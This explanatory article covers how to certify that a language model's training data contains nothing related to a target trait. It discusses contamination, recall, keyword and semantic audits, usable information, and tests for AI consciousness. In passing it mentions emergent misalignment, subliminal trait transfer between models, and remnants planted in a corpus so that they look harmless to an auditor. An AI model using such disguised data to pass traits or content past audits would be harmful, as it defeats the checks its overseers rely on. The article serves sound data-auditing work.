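# Certifying That a Training Set Contains Nothing Related to a Target Trait

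## Why some experiments depend on what the training data leaves out

A language model is a program that learns from a body of text called its training corpus. Some experiments and safety measures depend on what that corpus leaves out. For example, a researcher may report that a model has a skill or a preference that nobody taught it. The report is only as credible as the evidence that nobody did. The skill, behaviour, belief or preference in question is called the target trait. A certificate of absence states that a dataset lacks a defined kind of content, and gives the method behind that claim, its scope and a bound on its error.

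People often claim, without evidence, that a model's training data left something out. In 2022 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience the company's language model PaLM answering questions in Bengali, and said that it "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences alongside their translations. A year later the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that the model had picked up a language it was not trained to know. BuzzFeed News reported an objection from Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who pointed out that Bengali made up 0.026% of PaLM's training data, according to Google's own paper. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali, but that it had not trained the model to translate.

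Pichai's narrower claim was also wrong. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's corpus for accidental translations and found more than 30 million translated pairs across 44 languages, including 43,046 between Bengali and English.

It is harder to tell whether those pairs explain what Pichai showed on stage. Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without the translations, which made up 0.5% of the training examples. They scored the models with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. In a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), removing the translations lowered the score for translating the best-represented languages into English by 7.4 points. With 8 billion parameters, the drop was two or three points. PaLM itself had 540 billion, and the small models could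 barely translate Bengali and other poorly represented languages in the first place, so the experiment leaves the Bengali case open.

For common languages, the evidence has since become stronger. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch after removing every document that mixed two languages, about 2% of the corpus. The average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained real translations, roughly a seventh of those removed, raised the score to 20.2. Restoring instead the much larger group in which the languages alternate without translation raised it only to 12.4. At least in models of this size, a translation ability that looks untaught came largely from documents that made up a fraction of a percent of the training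 text.

### The vocabulary of training data

A corpus consists of documents, which for PaLM were web pages, conversations and books. Software splits these into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and PaLM's corpus had 780 billion of them. Google trained the model on blocks of exactly 2,048 tokens, joining short documents and splitting long ones to fit. A sentence and its translation from the same web page could therefore end up in different blocks, so an auditor who reads the web pages sees the text divided differently from how the model saw it in training.

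Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a corpus. Fine-tuning takes an already trained model, called the base model, and trains it further on a much smaller dataset, usually to give it a task or a manner of speaking. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives typical sizes of about 0.6 billion tokens of example dialogue for fine-tuning and 4 trillion tokens for pretraining. Because a fine-tuned model has been trained on both datasets, a certificate for the fine-tuning data does not cover everything the model learned from. In distillation, a student model trains on the output of a teacher model, so the teacher's own training set may matter too.

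An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Briakou and colleagues used embeddings to find translations. They took each sentence in the less frequent language of a document, found the nearest sentence in the other language, and counted the two as a translation if the distance between their embeddings was below a threshold of 0.6. The number of pairs found depends heavily on this threshold. For French and English, the same corpus yielded about 550,000 pairs at 0.15, 3.3 million at 0.6 and 9.1 million at 0.9. A classifier, which is a program that sorts texts into categories, usually gives each text a score, and a person sets the threshold for counting the text as a match.

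### Four kinds of work that need a claim of absence

**Narrow training.** Some researchers fine-tune a model on one small subject and look for changes elsewhere. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a model to refuse requests for help with harassment, then checked whether it also refused requests involving dangerous chemistry and biology. Those refusals would be no surprise if the fine-tuning data had covered chemistry and biology. This design is now common. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 fine-tuning dataset files that researchers have reported to cause emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow task.

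**Models without dangerous knowledge.** A developer may remove hazardous text before training so that the model never learns the dangerous information. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this with text on biological threats. The Chinese company Moonshot did something similar with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in and 33.3% for the previous model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Either the filter missed a good deal or most of the skill came from ordinary programming text, and the scores alone don't show which.

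Benchmarks that test problem-solving depend on the model not having trained on the answers. A benchmark is contaminated if its test items or their equivalents are in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites contamination as one reason the company stopped reporting scores on a popular set of 500 programming problems.

People write constantly about their inner lives, and a model can imitate them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to distrust a model's descriptions of its own thinking. To avoid this problem, its experiments alter the model's internal activity and check whether the descriptions change to match. Šekrst instead looked for the source of the stock phrases chatbots use to deny being conscious. These phrases were almost absent from the pretraining text Šekrst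 searched but common in the small set of dialogues that developers chose for fine-tuning. Denials or affirmations of consciousness that developers trained into a model are poor evidence about its inner life.

### Precision, recall and prevalence

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 documents, 20 of which are related to the target trait. An audit flags 30 documents and passes the other 970 as clean.

| | Target documents | Harmless documents | Total |
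|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Passed as clean | 4 | 966 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all documents that are target documents (20 of 1,000, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged documents that are target documents (16 of 30, or 53%). Recall is the share of target documents that the audit finds (16 of 20, or 80%).

For a certificate of absence, recall matters more than precision and is harder to measure. An auditor can measure precision by reading the 30 flagged documents, but measuring recall requires knowing about the four documents that the audit missed, which are unmarked among the other 970. In the filter that Shao and colleagues used, for example, a quick automatic test picked out 5% of the corpus as possibly bilingual, and a language model then confirmed about 2% of the corpus. The quick test therefore had a precision of around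 40%, but that figure doesn't show how many bilingual documents remained in the other 95%.

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure when prevalence is low, because an audit that flagged nothing would still be right about 980 of the 1,000 documents. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports the same problem in corpora that developers described as English. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, which is within the error rate of a strong language classifier, but this still amounted to hundreds of millions of foreign-language tokens, and the models gained some ability in those languages. Likewise, an audit with the error rates in the table would miss four million target documents in a corpus of a billion.

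### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

Reading a million harmless documents doesn't confirm that a dataset contains no target documents if others remain unread, because a single target document is enough to disprove it.

OpenAI's study of programming problems shows how quickly a claim that training data excludes something can be refuted. For each problem, OpenAI had one model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task and its official solution word for word, down to the line numbers, which is enough to show that the problem was in the training data. Recovering nothing would not have shown that the problem was absent, because the model might have trained on the solution without storing it verbatim, or the questioner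 might have asked badly. OpenAI put a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, through the same procedure and found fewer and milder cases. It recommends that benchmark as less affected but does not call it clean.

Reading everything would solve the problem for a small dataset. Del Pinal and colleagues had two AI models screen 700 candidate prompts about harassment for chemical or biological content. They dropped the two prompts that were flagged and wrote that this "guarantees" the fine-tuned models never saw such content in training. That claim is nearly justified for the prompts, since a doubtful reader could check all 700 in an afternoon. But the screening they describe covers only the prompts. The training examples also included answers revised by another model and 500 examples of general helpfulness, and the base model had already been pretrained. Their theory is that fine-tuning draws out characters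 a model learned in pretraining, so the guarantee can only apply to what the models saw during fine-tuning.

Nobody can do the same for a pretraining corpus. Reading PaLM's 780 billion tokens at an ordinary pace would take one person more than four thousand years without sleep. Automatic tools are faster, but they miss things. Briakou and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they looked only for pairs that included English and could not detect translations shorter than a sentence. Short fragments can matter, too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on English documents containing occasional French phrases, and that researchers could then get basic French out of it. A classifier could have correctly labelled every one of those documents "English" without revealing the French in them.

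A certificate needs an error bound because a single target document would make the claim "there are no target documents" false, and ruling that out takes a complete reading of the training set. Evidence short of a complete reading can support the weaker claim that there is at most one target document in a million.

### False certificates and needless removal

An audit can certify a dataset as clean when target documents remain, or it can lead to the needless removal of harmless text. Lowering a classifier's threshold makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

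In a study of narrow training, falsely certifying the data as clean is a much worse error than removing examples needlessly, because it can turn the main finding into an artefact. Needless removal does almost no harm. Del Pinal and colleagues needed only 500 of their 700 prompts, so they could have discarded 200 on the slightest suspicion. Doubtful benchmark problems can also be discarded with little harm, as long as enough remain for the benchmark to measure anything.

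A developer who wants to sell a model has to care about both removing dangerous knowledge and keeping related useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to produce models that were bad at medicine but still good at biology. They trained models with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents, while preserving more of the models' ability in biology, because a document that contains a little medicine is often mostly about something else.

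Needless removal probably does the most harm in tests for behaviour that a model could have copied. Text about thoughts and feelings appears throughout novels, letters and forum posts. A filter strict enough to remove all of it would leave a model without the words to report an inner state, so the lack of a report would not be evidence that the model had no such state. Even in simpler experiments, heavy filtering makes it hard to tell whether a skill disappeared because the target text was removed or because so much other text was removed with it. Shao and colleagues dealt with this by putting back one kind of document at a time, which is good practice for anyone who filters before an experiment.

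### Accidental and deliberate remnants

Target documents that survive an audit are remnants, and it matters how they got into the corpus. Some are accidental, such as the translated abstract at the front of a French thesis. Accidental remnants tend to follow the general make-up of the corpus. Briakou and colleagues found that, across languages, the amount of ordinary text in a language correlated at 0.94 with the number of documents containing translations. An auditor can estimate how common accidental remnants are by reading a random sample, provided the sample is large enough and the auditor recognises them.

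A deliberate remnant is text that somebody placed or disguised to get past the audit. That person chooses how much of it there is and what it looks like. If they plant 100 documents in a corpus of a billion, a random sample of 10,000 has about one chance in a thousand of containing any of them. A reader who does draw one may still pass it, because its author wrote it to look harmless. A sampling argument therefore depends on the assumption that nobody was hiding anything. That assumption is reasonable for a laboratory's own 700 prompts, but much less so for text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

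Model-generated text can pass a trait from a teacher model to a student even when the text has no visible connection to the trait. This is called subliminal learning, and a careful reader would find nothing in such text even though nobody hid anything. Because of this possibility, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds two datasets drawn from human answers to chemistry questions online.

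## What "nothing related to the trait" can mean

A certificate that a dataset holds nothing related to a target trait could be making any of five claims, and a dataset can satisfy some of them while failing others. Suppose the trait is a preference for owls. A company has a chatbot, A, that prefers owls to all other animals, and it wants to train a new model, B, without that preference. It could claim any of the following about B's training data:

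- *No mention.* No document contains a word or phrase from a fixed list, such as "owl" and "owls".
- *No content.* No document states, describes or displays the preference, in any wording or language.
- *No evidence.* A reader with a stated amount of background knowledge could not work out the preference from the documents, even by combining them.
- *No dependence.* The process that produced the data was exactly as likely to produce this dataset, or any other, whether or not A preferred owls.
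- *No effect.* After training on the data, B prefers owls no more and no less than it would after training on a matched control set, meaning a dataset of the same size and kind without the suspect material.

The last claim compares two averages:

effect = (average owl score of B trained on the data) − (average owl score of B trained on the control set)

Measurements of the training set's effect on the trait have to be averaged over several training runs, because two runs on the same data rarely produce quite the same model. For the same reason, nobody can show that the effect is exactly zero, so the certificate has to include a threshold below which an effect counts as none.

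### The five claims on small examples

The sentence "A's favourite animal is the owl" could break all five claims at once. Other documents break only some of them. Imagine that B's training data contains one of these:

- a line from a bird guide: "Owls cannot move their eyes in their sockets."
- a paraphrase: "A likes no creature so much as the one that hoots at night."
- a translation: "Das Lieblingstier von A ist die Eule."
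- clues in three separate documents: "Offered five mugs, A chose the one with the Greek one-euro coin on it." "Offered five posters, A chose Athena's bird." "The Greek one-euro coin shows Athena's bird."
- numbers that A wrote when someone asked for random ones: 412, 87, 653, 290.

| | Mentions owls? | Is about the preference? | Lets a reader infer it? | Depends on A's preference? | Can change B? |
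|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird guide | Yes | No | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Paraphrase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Not in English | Yes | Yes, with German | Yes | Yes, if B has learned German |
| Clues | No | No | Yes, together | Yes | Perhaps, if B can combine them |
| Numbers | No | No | Not by reading them | Yes, if the preference alters A's choice of numbers | Perhaps, if B is similar enough to A |

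A search for "owl" flags only the bird guide, which is harmless. Benchmark researchers call the paraphrase a semantic duplicate, meaning the same content in different words. The clues are indirect evidence, meaning data that never states or shows the trait but lets a learner infer or acquire it. The numbers are the kind of text involved in subliminal learning.

Proving the hardest of these claims doesn't prove the rest. A children's story about a robot that adores owls, by an author who has never heard of A, doesn't depend on A's preference, but it is about a preference for owls, and B might copy it. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to print exactly the numbers A wrote, the printout would have no connection with A, but training B on it would have the same effect as training B on A's file, because the two are identical. Independence guarantees only that B's preference won't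 vary with A's, which may be enough for someone worried about a teacher model passing a trait to its student.

### Mention without effect, and effect without mention

A document can state the trait outright and still make no difference to the model, probably most often because other documents contain the same statement. If a thousand documents state that A loves owls, removing any one of them changes nothing. A tester who removed them one at a time would find no effect each time and might wrongly conclude that the whole collection was harmless. Clues can mislead a tester in a similar way, since each may have no effect without the others.

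The training method matters too. In their experiments on removing medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford compared two ways of treating medical tokens. One replaced each token with a placeholder. The other, called loss masking, left the token visible as context but did not train the model to predict it. A search of the loss-masked text would still find every medical word, yet the models learned far less medicine than models trained normally. The visible words did seem to teach them something, though. When the researchers later trained their largest models on medical text to see how fast the ability came back, the model that had seen placeholders needed about four times as much text to catch up as the model trained with loss masking.

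The opposite case, where text affects the trait without mentioning it, is harder to guard against. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to recognise tokens related to medical *knowledge*, but they point out that they wanted to remove whatever improves medical *capability*. Some medical text teaches the model nothing useful, while text that contains no medicine can still improve its medical capability. For example, a page on Greek word roots or on how to eliminate wrong answers in a multiple-choice exam might help a model with medical questions, though no reader would label it medical.

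The substitute worked well for medicine. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford estimate that a model trained on unfiltered text could match their largest filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. These results are strong evidence that filtering greatly reduced medical ability, but they don't show that the remaining text had no effect on it. Medicine also has distinctive words, such as "catheter", that a preference or a habit of deception lacks, so a classifier trained to spot the topic may be much worse at identifying the text that produces the behaviour.

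### Why a finished file has no mutual information with a trait

The no-dependence claim has an exact mathematical form. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For data X and a trait Y, it is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y), the entropy of Y, is the uncertainty about the trait before anyone looks at the data, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

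Statistical leakage is information carried by patterns in the data rather than by the data's meaning. Suppose the company tosses a coin to decide whether A will prefer owls, then asks A for random numbers. An owl-loving A picks an odd number 60% of the time, and an indifferent A 40% of the time. An observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the preference. After seeing one number, the observer can guess the coin toss correctly 60% of the time and has 0.971 bits of uncertainty left, so the number carries only 0.029 bits of information about the preference. But if A chooses each number independently, an observer who counts the odd ones among 100 will guess correctly about 98% of the time.

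If X is a single finished file, the mutual information between X and Y is zero, because the file doesn't vary. Observing X when it has only one possible value gives no information about Y, so H(Y | X) equals H(Y). This is as true of an essay praising owls as of a list of numbers. The dependence between X and Y was a property of the process that produced the file, which included the coin toss, A's habits and the request for numbers.

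An auditor who has only the file therefore can't certify that there was no dependence. Even a strange excess of odd numbers could have come by chance from an A with no preference. The auditor needs to know how the file was made and what the same procedure would have produced from a different A. These are questions about provenance, the record of where data came from, when it was made, and by whom or what. The certificate also has to name what is supposed to vary, as in "independent of whether the teacher prefers owls", because "independent of owls" isn't a definite claim.

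### Information that a particular learner can use

Another drawback of mutual information as a measure of relatedness is that it ignores how much computation is needed to extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else.

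Xu and colleagues replace the all-powerful observer with one who can use only a limited set of prediction methods, V:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average error that any method in V can achieve when predicting the trait from the data, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability the method assigned to the right answer. H_V(Y | ∅) is the smallest average error without the data. The information that this observer can use is H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

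The formula gives ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method, and it gives zero for every V if X and Y are independent. In other cases, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message doesn't increase its mutual information with the plans, but it makes the plans far easier to predict for someone who can read only plain text.

In the owl example, the German sentence has no usable information for predictors that know only English, but a great deal for those that also know German. The list of 100 numbers has almost none for a person reading down it, but nearly a full bit for a program that counts odd numbers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that the amount depends on the learner's inductive biases (the kinds of pattern it tends to pick up) as well as on how complicated a pattern it can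 represent. Two models of the same size may therefore get different amounts of usable information from the same text.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version for single examples. It compares how well a model predicts the answer with and without one input, and the score can be negative if the model predicts better without it. Even when this score is used to measure the information in one finished document, it still depends on the choice of a process, because somebody first has to fit the predictors to many examples of text with and without the trait.

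The most useful result for an auditor is probably Xu and colleagues' proof that, if V is not too complex, usable information can be estimated from a sample with a bounded error. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. An auditor could collect numbers from many teachers, some with the trait and some without, train classifiers to tell the two groups apart, and report, with a stated confidence, an upper limit on how many bits these classifiers can extract. That limit would apply only to the kind of classifier used, and B may be sensitive to patterns that such classifiers can't represent.

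B also has a different task from the classifiers, which predict whether the writer had the trait. B learns to predict the next token, and may change in other ways as it does so. A pattern that a classifier detects easily might not change B's preferences. So usable information is a better guide than mutual information to what a learner could get from the data, but it doesn't measure the effect on B. Measuring that effect directly requires training B on the data, which doesn't help if the aim was to certify the data before training on it.

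All this suggests that "related to the trait" is incomplete unless it specifies a learner. Two of the five claims can be stated without naming one. "No mention" requires only a list of words, but that makes it weak evidence about whether the text is related to the trait. Strict independence applies to every observer, however powerful, but it is very hard to establish for ordinary text and would not rule out the owl-loving robot in the children's story. For the other three claims, an auditor has to state which learner is supposed to be unable to learn the trait and what that learner already knows.

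### A test that needs an AI without human talk of consciousness

In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test that depends on a very demanding claim of absence. In their Scientific American article *Is Anyone Home?*, they observe that nearly every adult easily grasps ideas such as two minds swapping bodies or life after death. They argue that a being with no experience of its own would find such ideas extremely hard to understand. Their AI Consciousness Test would ask a machine increasingly difficult questions. At the lowest level, examiners would ask whether it thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self. At the highest, they would check whether it invents and uses a concept based on consciousness without human help.

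A machine could also pass by repeating what people have written. Schneider and Turner therefore want to keep it in a "box", without access to the internet, and to deny it "any knowledge of the world", especially about conscious experience and the brain. The condition is looser in Schneider's 2019 book, which discusses the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, quote her there as asking developers to keep the machine from gaining "too much" knowledge of the world. Some loosening was unavoidable, since a machine with no knowledge of the world couldn't hold a conversation.

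How much related vocabulary is too much? One of Schneider's sample questions asks the machine whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program, and how it would react if it learned that this would happen. The question avoids words like "consciousness", "soul" and "mind", but Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that the machine must already understand "survive", and presumably its opposite. It also needs words for the reactions that examiners hope to see, perhaps fear or sadness. It could then link deletion to death and death to sadness, and answer that it would be sad to learn of its deletion.

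The developers could truthfully certify that the training data contained no mention of consciousness, and arguably no content about it, and the machine would still have had all the clues it needed to give that answer. Udell and Schwitzgebel use the term "epistemic sweet spot" for knowing enough to understand the questions but too little to fake the answers. They doubt that this spot is easy to hit, but assume for the sake of argument that developers can find it.

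Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection, which they call the audience problem, would apply even if the certificate were perfect. Only people who worry that a machine might convincingly appear conscious without having the right internal structure need such a test. But if the machine passes, there will be some mechanical account of how it produced its answers, and a person with that worry has no reason to think the account must involve consciousness.

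The objection seems right about what passing would prove, but a certificate is still useful because a good one would rule out one rival explanation, that the machine copied its answers from people. Other explanations would remain. Udell and Schwitzgebel themselves see value in the approach if examiners also study the mechanism behind the answers.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, described a similar experiment in a talk that Stanford's entrepreneurship centre, STVP, published as *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2024). Teachers would train an AI through carefully controlled conversations about balls, castles and toys, never mentioning consciousness. Then someone would describe consciousness to it. Sutskever imagined the AI replying, "I've been feeling the same thing but I didn't know how to articulate it."

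In *Ilya Sutskever's test for AI consciousness*, the philosopher Robert Long likes the test but asks how the AI learned the words "feeling" and "know". It couldn't have given that answer if its teachers had banned those words, and if they hadn't, it had already heard people use them about their own experience. Sutskever allows talk of "the most surface level notions" of experience, so anyone certifying the training set would have to specify exactly which notions those are.

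### Could anyone remove the vocabulary of inner life?

Technical terms such as "consciousness", "sentience" and "qualia" (the philosophers' word for how experiences feel) would be easy to remove, and the corpus would still be ordinary English. Removing "hurt", "afraid" and "feel" would do more damage, and "know", "think", "see" and "want" are among the most common English verbs. Even with all these words gone, the remaining text would still rely on the ideas they express. "She looked for her keys in the wrong drawer" contains none of these words, but it makes little sense to a reader with no idea of wanting something or of being mistaken. The same is true of promises, lies, apologies and surprises.

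*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that removing mentions of consciousness is not enough, because thinking, understanding, reasoning and perception would have to go too, and what remained would be "anything but *human* knowledge". The paper's experiment is much weaker than this argument. Šekrst asked a model trained mainly on Wikipedia about the *Titanic*, got a plain factual answer, and took this as a sign of what happens when training data lacks subjective material. But the model can only extract answers from a text it is given, so it could not have talked about its inner life whatever its training. It is also a version of Google's BERT, and about a quarter of BERT's training text came from books, many of them novels.

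*Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, estimates that computing would cost $3 million to $30 million for a model large enough to be informative, and that preparing the full dataset would cost about $1 million. The plan includes hiring someone to try to sneak mentions of consciousness past the filter. What to filter is still undecided. If pain and pleasure are off limits, for example, it is unclear what to do with a biology textbook that describes how organisms react to harmful stimuli.

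One person replied that they were already training smaller models of this kind and had found it quite difficult to make sure the filters "really catch everything". They wanted to avoid getting a positive result and then having somebody find clear discussions of consciousness in the supposedly clean data. Another reader doubted the whole plan, arguing that a model trained on strictly enough filtered data would not understand the questions, and that any other model's answers would show only where the filter's cutoff was.

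A finding by Rathi and Radford supports the sceptic. Their filtered models separated medical from non-medical words almost as well as unfiltered models did, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model trained without talk of consciousness might likewise react differently to the topic just because it is unfamiliar.

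Developers could plausibly meet a weak standard for certification by removing explicit discussion of consciousness while keeping a usable language, but they could not also remove everything from which a capable learner might reconstruct the idea. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) avoids this problem by using agents that begin with no language and minimal exposure to human text. The agents develop their own signals because they need them to complete shared tasks. With so little human text to draw on, copying from people is a much less likely explanation for any structure that appears, but researchers also cannot ask the agents about body-swapping in English.

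For those who stay with English, a more practical idea from the LessWrong discussion is to filter out a different concept first, such as love, and see whether the model reconstructs it. If it reconstructs love as readily as consciousness, then a model that starts talking about consciousness has probably pieced the idea together from the remaining text.

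## Keyword audits and semantic audits

A keyword audit searches the data for listed words, phrases or exact token sequences. A semantic audit searches by meaning, using embeddings, trained classifiers or language models used as judges. A keyword audit is enough to support the claim that a dataset never mentions a trait. To claim that the dataset has no content about the trait, an auditor also needs a semantic audit, because people can describe a trait without using any of the listed terms.

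Suppose the company in the owl example wants to remove every description of a preference for owls, and its data includes this passage:

> Marta could have sponsored any bird in the sanctuary. She walked past the parrots and hawks and chose the one with the heart-shaped face. She says she likes it far more than any other bird.

Marta's favourite is the barn owl, but the passage never uses the word "owl".

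### Building the word list

An auditor could start with "owl" and "owls", then add species names and related words such as "owlet" and "hoot". A list made this way contains only the words the auditor thought of.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made their list by hand. It included terms that tend to appear in writing about dangerous AI, such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator", along with the names of AI companies and safety organisations and general technical vocabulary. To test whether language models behave worse because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed.

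The *Deep Ignorance* researchers, who wanted models without knowledge relevant to biological weapons, used a language model to write most of their list. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had selected as threat-related, then classified each term on its own as relevant to biological risk or not. To drop terms that are common throughout biology, the researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the threat-related papers rather than in papers on general biology.

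This left 6,178 terms. A random sample of 100 includes "filoviruses" (Ebola's family), but also "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". It also includes "coronaviruses", although Llama was instructed to leave out words that the pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus". A person should probably check a machine-made list before anyone uses it.

### Normalising the text and counting hits

A computer treats "owl", "Owl" and "OWL" as three different strings, so an auditor normalises the text before searching, usually by converting it to lower case and making hyphens, accents and spacing consistent. The auditor also has to decide whether to match only whole words, which would miss "owlish", or to allow partial matches, which would flag "bowl", "growl" and "knowledge".

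The next decision is how many listed terms a document must contain to be flagged. The *Deep Ignorance* filter required two or more, so a news story that mentioned one virus in passing would pass the filter. But a short document with a single listed term also passes, however relevant it is.

Tice and colleagues used two rules to flag documents. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough on their own. Otherwise, a document needed both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The two words could appear anywhere in the document, so a page that advertised a robot vacuum cleaner and warned about a dangerous staircase could be flagged as being about evil AI.

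None of these refinements would catch the passage about Marta. Adding "heart-shaped face" to the list would, but an auditor is unlikely to think of that phrase before seeing the passage.

### Exact search over very large corpora

A program can check a corpus for a whole list of terms in one pass. But if the auditor later thinks of another phrase, the program has to read everything again unless the corpus has been indexed. *Infini-gram Mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that indexed 46 terabytes of web text and can count the occurrences of any string in it within seconds.

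The method sorts all the endings of a text alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted list is *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na*, *nana*. Every string that occurs in the text is the start of at least one ending, and the endings that start with it are next to each other in the list. Two endings start with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice.

Storing the full sorted list takes several times as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues used a more compact structure called an FM-index, which is common in genetics. It keeps only a fraction of the list, plus the letter that comes before each ending. For "banana", these letters are *n*, *n*, *b*, nothing, *a*, *a*. A search for "ana" then works backwards:

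1. Three endings start with "a".
2. Two of these have an "n" before them, so "na" occurs twice.
3. Both endings that start with "na" have an "a" before them, so "ana" occurs twice.

The stored letters compress well, and the program can rebuild any part of the original text from them, so it doesn't need a separate copy. The index was 44% of the size of the corpus, whereas earlier systems needed 2 to 29 times the size of the corpus. Building it took the equivalent of 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors. Counting the occurrences of a string took less than 0.4 seconds for strings of up to 10 characters and up to 25 seconds for strings of 1,000 characters.

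The great advantage for an auditor is that each search covers all the indexed text rather than a sample, so if it returns no matches, the exact string isn't there. But searches are case-sensitive, so "Barn owl" and "barn owl" need separate ones. The system is also impractical for finding documents that contain several terms at once, so it couldn't easily apply either the two-term rule in *Deep Ignorance* or the robot-and-danger rule.

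The index is most useful for following up a discovery. An auditor who came across Marta's passage could search 46 terabytes for "heart-shaped face" and read the results. Outsiders could also use it to check published filters. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models on a version of DCLM, a large collection of web pages that is also in the index, and released its filtering code. Anyone could search DCLM for a threat-related phrase, run the filter on the documents that contain it, and count how many it would have let through.

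### Searching by meaning

**Embedding search.** The auditor writes a few examples of the target content, such as "She likes owls more than any other bird", and converts them and every document into embeddings. A program then measures how similar each document is to the examples, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The auditor flags every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

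Marta's passage would probably score quite high, since it is about somebody's favourite bird. So would a passage about a favourite parrot, and perhaps one about a woman who can't stand owls, because embeddings often capture the subject of a text better than its exact claim. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the parrot passage might also miss Marta's.

Embedding similarity can also miss a relevant paragraph in a long document. Suppose a document's embedding is the average of its ten paragraph embeddings. One paragraph matches the auditor's example perfectly, while the other nine cover the same unrelated subject and share an embedding orthogonal to the example's. The whole document's similarity to the example is 0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.9²), or about 0.11, although the matching paragraph would score 1 on its own.

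**Trained classifiers.** A classifier learns from examples that people or models have labelled as target or harmless. It can detect combinations of words that nobody would put on a list, so it might recognise Marta's passage if its examples included birds described by their appearance. But it learns whatever separates the two groups of examples. If all the target examples came from birdwatching forums and all the harmless ones from newspapers, it could learn to distinguish forum posts from newspaper articles instead of detecting the target trait.

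**Language-model judges.** A language-model judge reads each document alongside a written definition of the target and decides whether the document fits. A capable model could very likely identify the bird with a heart-shaped face. It can also detect that Marta prefers this bird to the others, which an embedding may not capture.

A judge's decisions depend on its instructions. *Deep Ignorance* used Llama to judge documents, with instructions to count borderline text as threat-related and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID. These instructions favour recall over precision.

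**Pipelines.** Having a large model judge hundreds of millions of documents is expensive, so developers often use a cheap method to select candidates and a costlier one to examine them. The recall of a two-stage pipeline is a product:

overall recall = (recall of the cheap stage) × (recall of the costly stage on the documents it receives)

If the first stage finds 98% of target documents and the second stage correctly identifies 90% of those, the pipeline finds about 88%. The second stage can improve precision by clearing harmless documents, but it can't recover anything the first stage missed. If the first stage is a keyword list, Marta's passage would never reach the second stage, even if the judge there were perfect.

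### The *Deep Ignorance* filters and models

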